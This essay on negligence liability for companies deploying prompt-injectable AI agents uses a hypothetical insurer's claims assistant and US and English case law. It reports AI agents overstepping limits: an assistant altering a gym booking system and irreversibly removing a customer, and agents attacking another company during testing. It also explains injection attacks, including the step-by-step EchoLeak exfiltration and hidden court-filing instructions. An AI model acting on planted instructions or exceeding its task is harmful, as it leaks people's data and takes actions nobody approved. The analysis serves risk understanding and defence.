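# What reasonable care means for companies deploying manipulable AI agents

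## What a manipulable agent is and what reasonable care means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can look things up, send messages or change records as well as answer questions. Businesses use agents for jobs such as sorting email, paying invoices and handling complaints, which involve reading a lot of text from strangers. Some of those strangers are attackers who write text that the model follows as if it were instructions from its operator, a technique called prompt injection. Models have become better at resisting it, but no known defence stops every attempt, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI thinks the problem is unlikely ever to go away completely.

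When such an attack hurts someone, the attacker is often anonymous or abroad, so the person who has lost money or privacy turns to the company that ran the agent. Unless a more specific rule applies, courts in England and the United States will then usually ask whether the company took reasonable care, which is the test in negligence law. The law expects precautions in proportion to the danger and accepts that even careful companies sometimes cause harm. How much care it expects from a company that knows outsiders can fool its agent is still largely an open question.

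### How an injection works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, the tools it can use, the environment it runs in, and a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around the model. The agent plans a step, takes it, reads the result, and repeats this loop until it has finished or needs a human.

On each turn of the loop, ordinary software assembles everything the model needs into one long text. The operator's standing instructions usually come first, then the task, then whatever the tools have fetched, such as a web page or a stranger's email. The software splits this text into tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model computes a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats. If the output is a command to a tool, the software carries it out. The calculation has no separate place for text that the model should treat as information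 and not as instructions.

Older software had a similar weakness, which programmers learned to fix. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. The fix was to send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because they don't separate data from instructions and only predict the next token. Prompt injection, it argues, may therefore never be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

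Developers use special markers to label which parts of the stream come from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give these parts different weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. An experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests why. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the trace left by the label itself. They then relabelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. If the labels determined how the model perceived a passage's source, the classifier should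 have reported "tool" nearly every time. Instead, across four models, it put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 per cent and that of "tool" at no more than 20 per cent.

The model internally represents text that sounds like a user's request as a user's request, even when the text is labeled as something else. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose almost steadily as this confusion increased. They tested four models of modest size and left larger ones to future work.

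In a direct prompt injection, an attacker types malicious text into the chat. Indirect prompt injection, the kind that matters most for agents at work, hides the text in material that the agent reads during a task. The lawyers Bush and Gray point out in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that this lets an attacker reach a system without accessing it directly. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), and they already had in mind assistants that read email, hold personal data and send messages. Indirect injection also seems harder to prevent. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

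Planted text doesn't have to be hidden or look like an attack. Attackers sometimes use white letters on a white page, but LLRX's *Prompt Injection*, a guide for lawyers, notes that ordinary visible prose also works. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a friendly office email about restructuring materials. One of its action items says that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". To catch this, a filter would have to detect that the authorisation is false, and nothing in the email reveals that.

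Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, because it holds authority of its own and someone without that authority induces it to act on their behalf. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, adds that the agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and the company may take longer to notice. Both effects will matter in any later dispute.

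### A home insurer's claims assistant

In a hypothetical case, a home insurer buys a claims assistant from a software firm to answer claims correspondence faster. The firm built the assistant on a language model owned by a larger company, which sells access to the model.

The larger company is the model provider, which trains the model and supplies access to it. The software firm is the integrator, which builds an agent from a model, tools and permissions and supplies it to others. The insurer is the deployer, which uses the agent in its own business. One company can fill two or all three of these roles, as when a model provider sells a finished agent or a large bank builds its own.

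The assistant reads incoming email, can open any of the insurer's 200,000 customer files and can write to any address. A message arrives that appears to be about a leaking roof. Below the question about the roof, the sender has added a paragraph, in lettering too faint for a person to notice, telling the assistant to collect customer files and send them to an outside address. When the assistant opens the email, the paragraph enters the same stream of text as the insurer's instructions, and the model treats it as one more of them. It uses the file tool to collect the files and the mail tool to send them to the outside address. Both tools work exactly as the integrator built them to.

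Nobody at the three companies wanted this, but each company influenced whether it could happen. The model provider's training determined how easily planted text could manipulate the model. The integrator wrote a mail tool that accepts any address, and the insurer connected the assistant to all of its files and let it work unsupervised. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech*, a law firm's commentary on English law, ties responsibility to control rather than mere involvement. It can be hard to establish who had control, because the insurer may have accepted the integrator's default settings, and the integrator may have had only the model provider's claims about how well the model resists attack.

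### The three conditions for data theft

The theft required three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way of communicating with the outside. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, named this combination the "lethal trifecta". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can easily trick an agent that combines all three into handing over the data. The insurer's assistant combines them because it can access the files, read the inbox and send mail.

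If any one of the three conditions is missing, the planted paragraph may still fool the model, but the theft fails. The conditions are useful to lawyers as well as engineers because they direct attention to decisions somebody made, rather than to whether the model can be tricked, which nobody can rule out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule, under which an agent should meet no more than two of the three conditions in any one session unless a human, or some equally reliable check, approves what it does.

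The insurer can hardly follow the rule by cutting off untrusted content, because an assistant that reads only email from trusted senders cannot run a claims inbox. It could more easily restrict outgoing messages. The mail tool could send only to the address in the claimant's file, or hold each message to a new address until an employee approves it. According to Willison, vendors who fixed leaks of this kind usually did so by blocking the route the data took out. But they first had to find every such route, and an agent can also leak data by loading an image from the web or showing someone a link to click.

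An agent's access to data can be limited rather than removed. David C relays a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing a party's text, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading a policyholder's email could then open only that policyholder's file. A forger posing as a policyholder might still get one file, which would harm that customer, but could not get the other 199,999.

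Meta's version of the third condition is wider than Willison's, since it includes changing things as well as communicating. The wider version seems right for the insurer, because if the assistant could also edit the bank details used to pay claims, an attacker could steal money without any file leaving the company. Meta also concedes that its rule does not cover everything. A person asked to approve an action may click without reading, and an agent that satisfies the rule can still give a customer false information that an attacker planted.

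### Attacks, mistakes and agents that go too far

The same files could reach the same stranger without any attacker. A language model sometimes misreads a plain request, and it sometimes makes false statements fluently, which engineers call hallucination. The claims assistant might invent an email address for a builder and send a customer's file there. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines an injection as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model, so this error would not be one.

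Attacks also differ from mistakes in that an attacker looks for a system's weak spot and can keep trying with almost no effort. LLRX calculates that if each attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

An agent can also exceed its task when nobody has attacked it and it has not misunderstood the facts. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user got the classes but had not approved these methods. Similarly, the insurer's assistant could be told to clear the backlog and close difficult claims without reading them.

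Finally, an attacker may steal the agent's credentials without manipulating the model. Bush and Gray distinguish this from injection and cite the 2025 theft of access tokens for the Drift chat agent, which exposed customer data at more than 700 organisations.

Narrow permissions limit the damage in every one of these cases, so the differences between them may not matter much to an engineer. They do matter to a lawyer, because a criminal's free choice comes between the company's conduct and the harm in only some of the cases.

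### The elements of negligence

A person who sues in negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. A duty of care exists if the law requires the defendant to take reasonable care toward that person or a group they belong to. The defendant breaches that duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of precaution the law expects from someone with that duty. The breach causes the harm if the harm would not have happened without it, and if nothing that came in between was so independent of the breach that the law stops holding the defendant responsible. Damage is a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

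The successful injection does not show that the insurer breached its duty of care, since even a careful insurer would sometimes be fooled. But if the insurer knew that no filter catches everything, it had more reason to ask why the assistant could open 200,000 files and write to anyone. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution may be a poor use for a language model. On that view, the insurer may have been careless to deploy the assistant at all.

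Causation is difficult for a different reason. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published a statement on how English private law deals with unintended AI harms. The statement does not bind any court, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes, but judges are likely to read it. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it treats misuse of an AI system and harm from a system's autonomous actions in nearly opposite ways. It compares misuse to a crime committed with a knife, for which the knife's maker is not generally liable. That answer may change if the system was obviously dangerous and lacked safeguards, or if the company could and should have prevented the misuse. When an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, its developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

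An injection fits neither description well. A criminal chose the goal, as with the knife, but the insurer's agent opened the files and sent them, using permissions the insurer had given it. Unlike a knife, the agent can also act on instructions in the material it receives. Lawyers call the criminal's conduct an intervening act. The insurer's liability will depend largely on whether a court sees that act as the real cause of the loss or as something the insurer should have guarded against.

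### Other routes to liability

The stolen files might lead to claims other than negligence. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner have said it is unclear whether failing to test a model against injection falls under negligence, product liability or some law that does not yet exist.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability, which makes a producer liable for damage caused by a defective product, however careful the producer was. The Act probably does not cover the claims assistant in England at present. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it covers AI only inside physical products such as robots, and pure software is unlikely to count as "goods", though the Law Commission intends to review the point.

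A regulatory breach is a failure to meet a duty that a statute or a regulator imposes, such as keeping personal data secure. The regulator can act without proof of loss, and the usual result is an order or a fine, which does not in itself compensate customers. The standard may resemble reasonable care, since many security rules require "appropriate" or "reasonable" measures, but a different body applies it for a different purpose.

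Contractual liability depends on what the parties promised each other. An integrator that promised its assistant would never send data to an unapproved address breaks that promise if the assistant sends files to one, however much care the integrator took. An integrator that promised only reasonable skill is held to something close to the negligence test. Under the UK statement, as Freshfields reports it, contract is expected to be the main basis for dividing losses among the companies in an AI supply chain. The insurer's customers also have contracts, which are their policies. But a claims file also names people who have no contract with the insurer, such as the downstairs neighbour who gave a statement about the leak. Unless a statute gives that neighbour a claim, negligence may be the only one available, and the neighbour would first have to show that the insurer owed them a duty of care.

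## To whom a deployer owes a duty, and for what harm

The closest precedents for the claims of the neighbour and the insurer's customers are American lawsuits over stolen data. There, too, a criminal took the information and the victims sued the company that held it. Duty depends mostly on state common law, which judges develop case by case, so a company may owe a duty in one state but not in another.

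### The argument for a duty

The argument that a company must protect the personal data it holds can be set out in five premises:

1. A company that collects people's data and keeps it on a system reachable from the internet is doing something, and not merely failing to help.
2. Anyone whose actions put others at risk must take reasonable care to protect them from unreasonable danger.
3. Storing the data without adequate security creates a risk that criminals will steal and misuse it.
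4. The company should have expected such a crime, so the thief's choice does not end the company's responsibility.
5. The victims' losses are of a kind that negligence law compensates.

If all five are true, the company owes a duty of care to the people whose data it holds, and must compensate them when its carelessness lets a thief in.

In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania accepted every step of this argument, at least on the facts the claimants alleged. According to their complaint, thieves had taken the Social Security numbers, tax forms and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, and used them to file fraudulent tax returns. Two lower courts had rejected the claim. The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and saw no accepted standard for judging how well a company protects data. The intermediate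 appeal court thought it unnecessary to make employers pay for more security when nothing could prevent breaches altogether. A company whose agent had followed an injected instruction could make the same argument about injections. Judge Musmanno, dissenting in the intermediate court, replied that a duty does not have to prevent all harm.

The Supreme Court did not need to weigh these policy concerns, because it saw the case as an existing duty applied to new facts. UPMC had argued that it merely possessed the data, as any employer does, and that the criminals had created the risk. The court disagreed, reasoning that UPMC's own conduct had exposed its employees to the theft. UPMC had required them to hand over the information and, by their account, had stored it without proper encryption, firewalls or authentication.

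Whether a duty is old or new could matter for AI agents as well. A claimant will want to describe a prompt injection as another way of letting thieves reach stored data, while the deployer will prefer to call it a new problem for legislators to address.

### Georgia's narrower duty

Georgia's courts do not recognise a general duty to protect others from unreasonable risks. *Georgia Department of Labor v. McConnell* settled this in 2019 (summarised by Justia). A department employee had accidentally emailed about 1,000 recipients a spreadsheet containing the names, Social Security numbers and other details of 4,757 people who had applied for unemployment benefits or other services. Thomas McConnell sued on behalf of everyone listed, alleging that they had paid for credit monitoring and that closing accounts had hurt their credit scores.

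Georgia's Supreme Court ruled against McConnell. It held that the two statutes he relied on did not support his claim, and that the law does not impose on everyone a duty "to all the world" to avoid putting people in unreasonable danger. It did not consider whether a narrower duty applied, because McConnell had not argued for one.

Such a duty appeared in *Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops, LLC* (2023), decided under Georgia law by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama. Carlos Ramirez had worked for Hojeij Branded Foods until 2014. Paradies, which runs airport shops and restaurants, later bought that company and its records of current and former employees. In October 2020, ransomware attackers broke into an administrative system and copied files containing Social Security numbers, including his. Paradies held such records on more than 76,000 people.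 Early in 2021, officials in Rhode Island and Kentucky told Ramirez that someone had claimed pandemic unemployment benefits in his name. Paradies notified him of the breach a few months later.

Ramirez sued for negligence and breach of an implied contract, on behalf of himself and the others affected. He alleged that Paradies had left the data unencrypted, kept old records it should have destroyed, and not taken the kinds of precautions that the US government and Microsoft recommend.

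At Paradies's request, the district court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence. The judge found that Ramirez had not alleged enough to show that Paradies could have foreseen the harm, as his negligence claim required. The complaint in an earlier Georgia case, *Purvis*, had been more specific. Ramirez had not alleged that Paradies knew, or had any particular reason to know, of public announcements about data breaches. His contract claim failed because he had not explained how either company had shown an intention to provide data security.

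The appeal succeeded on negligence. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that Paradies owes a duty to people with whom it has a special relationship, even if it may not owe one to all the world. Ramirez had to give Paradies his Social Security number as a condition of employment, and employers have long had a legal duty to protect employees from foreseeable dangers connected with their work. Paradies had also created a "potentially dangerous situation" by leaving a large database unsecured, and it had to do something about it.

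The appeal judges thought the district court had asked for too much detail, because a victim may know only what the company discloses in its letter, and the company has good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The judges could infer from Paradies's size (over $1 billion in sales and 10,000 employees) and the number of records it kept that it might have foreseen an attack, so the attackers' crime did not shield it from the claim.

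The implied contract claim failed again. A contract requires both sides to agree on its key terms. Ramirez asserted that there was an agreement to safeguard his data, but he gave no facts from which the court could infer that Hojeij had accepted any policy on keeping or protecting it.

The judges ruled on what Ramirez had to allege and did not decide whether Paradies was careless. They warned that he might have a harder time at summary judgment, a later stage when a claimant must produce evidence. They were also predicting how Georgia's Supreme Court would decide, and that court may still disagree.

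The two Georgia cases may not differ as much as their results. People who apply for benefits also have to hand over their details, so McConnell might have argued for a special relationship too. *Georgia Disallows State-Law Claims for Negligent Disclosure of Personal Data*, by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, distinguishes the cases on their facts, because McConnell alleged neither a crime nor any identity theft that followed directly from the disclosure. If that difference explains the results, the home insurer's customers would have a better claim after a prompt injection than after the assistant sent their files to a wrong address it had invented.

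### When the loss is only money

A court that accepts the duty may still refuse to compensate the loss. The broad form of the economic loss rule bars recovery in negligence for financial loss without physical injury or property damage. The theft of a Social Security number causes neither, so the broad rule would defeat most claims over stolen data. UPMC told the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania that most courts faced with such claims had dismissed them for this reason.

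The rule is meant to stop people from using negligence law to rewrite their contracts and to keep liability from spreading without limit. An older Pennsylvania case, *Aikens*, illustrates the second purpose. A train derailment damaged a manufacturing plant, production fell, and the plant's workers sued the railroad for lost wages. The court rejected their claim because otherwise everyone in the economic chain could sue.

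In *Dittman* the court adopted a narrower rule that depends on where the duty comes from. A claimant must sue in contract if the defendant owed the duty only under their contract, but can sue in negligence, even for purely financial loss, if the duty exists independently of that contract. The court drew this rule from an earlier case, in which it had let a builder sue an architect, with whom it had no contract, for extra construction costs that the builder blamed on misleading plans. UPMC's duty to take care in collecting and storing data did not depend on its employment contracts, so the employees could sue in negligence.

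A customer in Pennsylvania could therefore sue the insurer in negligence over careless storage, even if the policy also deals with data security. But if the policy promised more than reasonable care, for instance that no automated system would ever open a claims file, the customer could enforce that extra promise only by suing for breach of contract. In a state that applies the broad rule, the negligence claim might fail however careless the insurer had been. The Eleventh Circuit did not discuss the economic loss rule in *Ramirez*, so the decision offers little help here.

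### The risk of future identity theft

Many people whose data is stolen have lost nothing yet, but they worry, spend time checking their accounts, and may pay for credit monitoring. Courts disagree about whether they can sue before a thief uses the data.

In *Collins et al. v. Athens Orthopedic Clinic, P.A* (2019), the Supreme Court of Georgia disagreed with the state's Court of Appeals about whether a risk of future identity theft is an injury. A hacker stole the records of at least 200,000 patients, demanded a ransom and, when the clinic refused, offered some of the data for sale. The Court of Appeals threw out the patients' negligence claim, reasoning that credit monitoring guards against harm that is still speculative. The Supreme Court reversed. For the purposes of a motion to dismiss, it accepted that the patients faced an "imminent and substantial" risk of identity theft, and it held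 that this was an injury under Georgia law.

The thief's motives mattered a great deal to the court. It relied on the reasoning in *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus*, a 2015 federal decision, that hackers who steal customers' data presumably mean to misuse it sooner or later. It distinguished cases in which nobody knew whether a criminal had the data. In one, from Connecticut, a box of a bank's backup tapes had disappeared from a truck with a broken lock, and the tapes might have been sitting in a warehouse. An injection that tells the claims assistant to collect files and send them out looks much more like the hackers' theft than the disappearance of the tapes.

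The Georgia court cautioned that a criminal's involvement makes the injury easier to show but may make breach of duty harder to show, and it left the question of duty open. It also noted that the patients' risk might become easier or harder to prove over time, depending on whether they suffered identity theft.

In federal court, a claimant must also have standing under the US Constitution, which requires having suffered a concrete harm. The leading decision is the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), which is unrelated to the Paradies case. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The 1,853 people whose reports it had sent to other businesses could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. The Court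 held that a risk of future harm does not support a claim for damages unless the risk materialises or causes some separate harm.

Lower federal courts have reached different results on whether people whose data was stolen have standing to sue. A few months before *TransUnion*, in *Tsao v. Captiva MVP*, the Eleventh Circuit held that a restaurant customer lacked standing because his payment cards had been exposed to hackers but not misused. He could not create standing by cancelling the cards as a precaution. In 2022, after *TransUnion*, the Third Circuit let a former employee sue in *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* because a ransomware gang had published her data. The court counted her distress and the money she had spent protecting herself as present harm. Carlos Ramirez had an easier case than either, since someone had already used his Social Security number.

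The insurer's customers could compare themselves to the 1,853 class members in TransUnion, because their files have also left the company. But TransUnion's reports damaged reputations, and a stolen claims file usually does not. A customer who lacks standing in federal court might still succeed in a state court, which the federal standing rule does not bind.

### A customer, a stranger and a damaged business

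The customer whose file leaked from the insurer is in much the same position as Carlos Ramirez. The Eleventh Circuit relied partly on the old rules about employers, and an insurer is not an employer. But an insurer collects information as a condition of cover, and the judge in *Purvis* had already applied similar reasoning to patients. The insurer probably owes a duty to former policyholders too, since Ramirez had left his job six years before the theft and had never worked for Paradies.

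The deployer's duty is probably the same even though the assistant sent the files out itself, because deciding who and what can open a file is part of storing it. The customer may have more difficulty showing harm, especially if the file contains photographs of a damp ceiling and no bank details.

Whether the insurer owes a duty to the downstairs neighbour is less clear. The insurer also holds the neighbour's data, and in Pennsylvania collecting and storing it might be enough to create a duty. A Georgia court would ask whether the two had a special relationship, and giving one statement about a leak is weak evidence of one. Mixpanel made a similar argument in *Woodard v. OpenAI and Mixpanel*, which followed an ordinary cyberattack in November 2025. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it argued that the plaintiffs were OpenAI's customers and not its own. The plaintiffs dropped the case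 before the court could rule.

Now suppose the planted text makes the assistant write to a retired teacher who has never dealt with the insurer. The message comes from the insurer's real address and says she will receive a payment once she pays a release fee. She pays the fee and loses the money. She can easily show concrete harm, but duty is harder to show because the insurer never held her data and had no relationship with her. In Georgia, *McConnell* rules out the general duty she would most naturally rely on.

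She would have a stronger case in Pennsylvania, where the principle in *Dittman* covers anyone whose conduct creates an unreasonable risk to others. She could argue that the insurer created the risk by connecting a program that reads strangers' emails to a tool that can write to anyone. The argument is reasonable, but it extends the principle well beyond the stored data at issue in *Dittman*, and a court might worry about how many people such a program could write to.

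The architect's case does not help the teacher much either. It rests on a rule about businesses that supply false information to guide others in their transactions. The rule protects the people the business means to guide, and the insurer did not mean to guide the teacher. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has also refused to apply the rule to a gas company that marked its pipes wrongly, partly because the company was not in the business of supplying information.

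Data breach cases are even less useful for a business whose systems the agent damaged. The assistant might book repairs through a roofing company's scheduling system, and an injected instruction might make it delete a month of appointments. If the two companies have a contract, it will probably govern most of the dispute. Without one, the roofing company, like the teacher, has to establish a duty, and a court would have to decide whether deleted records count as damaged property. If they do, even the broad economic loss rule would not bar the claim.

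*Ford v. Jeffries*, a 1977 case that the Pennsylvania court cited in *Dittman*, may be a better precedent. A dilapidated building caught fire and damaged the property next door. The court was prepared to hold the building's owner responsible even if a third person had set the fire, because the building's condition made such a fire more likely. Nobody had entrusted anything to the owner. An agent that obeys strangers and can alter other companies' records might be a similar hazard. But *Aikens* suggests a limit, and the roofing company's customers would probably recover nothing because their repairs were merely delayed.

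The roofing company might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against breaking into computers. That law requires intent, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that, according to several law firms, no court has yet considered how to determine intent when an AI program causes the intrusion. When the intrusion results from an injection, the attacker plainly intended it, but the insurer appears not to have.

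### What courts have decided about injected agents

A search found no ruling on a claim by someone harmed through a prompt-injected AI agent, though an unreported or very recent one may exist. The prompt-injection cases it did find concern the people who write the hidden instructions. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe what appears to be the first American decision to punish an injection aimed at a court. In August 2026, in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut judge found that motions Matthew Elliott had filed without a lawyer contained white text on a white background telling any AI reading them to agree with his arguments. The judge took away his right to file electronically, so he now has to submit his papers in person. In May 2026, a Brazilian tribunal fined two lawyers 10 per cent of the value of the claim for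 similar hidden text.

Businesses have also begun to sue over prompt injection. In *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in Massachusetts in June 2025, one company accuses another of using prompt injection to extract its trade secrets. The plaintiff is the owner of the AI system, so the case does not raise the question of what that owner owes its customers.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI come closer in one respect, because they concern harm that a company's agents did to someone else. A public interest law group filed the first (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026), and California's attorney general filed the second (PYMNTS, *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill*, 2026). But the agents attacked another company during OpenAI's own testing, and not because an outsider had planted instructions.

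Under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by saying that the system acted autonomously. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that the statute does not settle how to divide responsibility among those involved. The retired teacher would still have to persuade a Californian court that the insurer owed her a duty.

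## When manipulation by an outsider is foreseeable

A company that owes a duty of care has to guard only against dangers that a reasonable company would expect. In *Ramirez* the Eleventh Circuit quoted an older Georgia decision, under which negligence depends on "what should be anticipated, rather than on what happened". The home insurer will say it never expected an email about a leaking roof to empty its customer files. Whether that argument helps depends on how specifically a court describes the event the insurer should have expected, and on what the insurer could have known about prompt injection at the time.

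### The kind of harm and the path to it

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company would have expected harm of that general kind, even if it could not have predicted exactly how it would happen. For the insurer, the kind of harm might be an outsider getting customers' data out of the claims system. Nobody could have predicted the whole sequence that led to it, including the faint lettering, the question about the roof and the order in which the assistant opened the files.

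*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) is a well-known British example. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a canvas shelter, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and he was severely burned. The House of Lords found for the boy even though the explosion was a freak event, because burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children could play with them.

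Foreseeability depends heavily on how broadly a court defines the kind of harm, as two 1997 decisions of Georgia's Supreme Court show. In *Sturbridge Partners v. Walker*, burglars had broken into empty flats in an apartment complex before an intruder raped a tenant in her flat. The court let a jury decide whether the landlord should have expected the attack, because a burglar may find somebody at home. In *Doe v. Prudential-Bache*, thieves and vandals had been active in a residents' garage before an attacker sexually assaulted a tenant there. The court held that the earlier crimes, all against property, gave the landlord no reason to expect the assault. The contrast is still useful, although Georgia has since passed a statute on crimes at dangerous premises.

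The insurer's customers and the downstairs neighbour should be able to show foreseeability easily, because theft of personal data is an obvious risk of an agent that can open every file. The roofing company whose appointments disappeared has a harder argument. The insurer could cite *Doe* and argue that reports of stolen data gave it no reason to expect deleted records. The roofing company could cite *Sturbridge* and reply that whoever can plant an instruction can use any tool the agent has. The roofing company's argument seems better, since the same weakness leads to both harms and the insurer knew which tools it had connected.

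The Eleventh Circuit noted that Georgia courts will not extend negligence law merely because a harm is foreseeable. Even if the retired teacher who paid a false release fee proved that the insurer should have expected that kind of fraud, she might still lose in Georgia because the insurer owed her no duty.

### When a crime excuses a careless company

A criminal's intervening act often relieves a careless defendant of liability. The Eleventh Circuit accepted this as the ordinary rule in Georgia but applied an exception for a defendant who had reason to anticipate the crime. It cited decisions about landlords, bus companies, doctors treating mental health patients, and employers.

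One of these, *Lillie v. Thompson* (1947), closely resembles the claims assistant's situation. A railroad employed a 22-year-old telegraph operator to work alone at night in an isolated building in its Memphis yards. According to her complaint, the railroad had reason to know that dangerous people frequented the yards. Her job was to hand messages to train crews, and the building had no window through which she could see who was at the door. One night she answered a knock, and a stranger beat her with a piece of iron. The US Supreme Court let her sue. The railroad had a duty to take reasonable precautions against the danger, even though it came from a crime.

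She had to open the door to find out who was knocking, and the assistant has to read an email to find out what it says. The employer and the deployer each set up a job that involves exposure to strangers.

The exception follows from the reason for requiring the precaution. If a company should lock a door because thieves may come, a thief's arrival does not excuse leaving it unlocked. English judges reasoned this way in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), where a decorator left a client's house unlocked for two hours and a thief walked in. The decorator had to pay for the stolen goods.

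English law is generally reluctant to hold people responsible for what strangers deliberately do. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals started a fire in an empty cinema that the retailer Littlewoods had bought, and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. Intruders had lit smaller fires there before, but nobody had told Littlewoods. The House of Lords held that the company was not liable. If someone had told it about the earlier fires, the neighbours would have had a much better case.

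In *Ramirez*, the Eleventh Circuit required very little knowledge of the particular threat, at least at the start of a lawsuit. It asked only whether Paradies could have foreseen a cyberattack, not ransomware on that particular administrative system. On that reasoning, the insurer could also have foreseen a cyberattack, and an injection is one kind of cyberattack.

If a court takes this view, the claimant may not need evidence about prompt injection to establish foreseeability, but she would still need it to show that the insurer was careless. Encryption and strong passwords protect files from someone who has no access to them, but the assistant had access. A company had a reason to limit what the agent itself could do only if it knew, or should have known, that outsiders can direct an agent through what it reads.

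A company's size also matters to foreseeability. The court contrasted Paradies with a "small business," which a Georgia statute defines as one with 300 or fewer employees or no more than $30 million in yearly receipts. A small insurance broker that rents the same assistant could argue that nobody would expect it to follow security research.

If the case gets that far, a jury will usually decide whether the crime was foreseeable, knowing that it happened. Monroy, who works for a trial consultancy, warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Monroy is writing about systems that exceed their limits, but jurors might well react similarly to a system that an outsider has fooled.

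### Evidence that deployers had notice

In law, "notice" is information that should have alerted a company to a danger. A claimant suing the insurer would probably begin by citing research. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023 and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat. Their paper is good evidence that a model provider had notice, because it employs people to read such papers, but weaker evidence that a home insurer did.

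EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is much closer to the insurer's case. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions. The instructions seemed to address the human recipient and did not mention AI, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injections.
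2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question on a related subject, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. The instructions led Copilot to put sensitive information from those documents into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image and, in doing so, sent the information to the attacker. The address passed through a Microsoft service that the browser already trusted.

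The employee did not have to click on anything, or even open the email. Aim Security told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and both made it public in June. Microsoft rated it critical and said it had affected no customers.

The insurer could use that last fact to argue that EchoLeak was a laboratory finding the vendor had fixed. But the fix closed one route and left the general weakness in place. EchoLeak also showed that a filter built by one of the world's largest software companies could miss an injection in an email, which is roughly what happened to the claims assistant. Anyone responsible for a similar product had reason to check it.

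The companies that make the models then began to publish their own warnings. In August 2025 Anthropic reported tests of a browser agent. The attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that make an agent do what the attacker wants, was 23.6 per cent without new protections and 11.2 per cent with them. In November Anthropic reported a rate of about 1 per cent for a newer model but said this was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. OpenAI's head of security called prompt injection an unsolved problem in October, when the company launched its own browser. In December OpenAI said the problem would probably never go away completely.

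Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's article in the same month. An official warning to organisations in general is harder for an insurer to dismiss than a vendor's blog post, because the agency's job is to advise them on cyber security. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance followed in 2026.

In an American court, a claimant can use such statements to show that a warning existed, without proving that every word of it was true. The statements are most damaging to the company that made them. Against a deployer, the claimant must also show that the deployer read the warning, or that a reasonable company in its position would have. The insurer might also argue that it can't be expected to find a complete fix when the makers have none. That may be a fair answer to the charge that it used a poor filter, but it doesn't help the insurer on foreseeability, because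 a company that knows there is no complete fix has good reason to expect some attacks to succeed.

### When ignorance stopped being plausible

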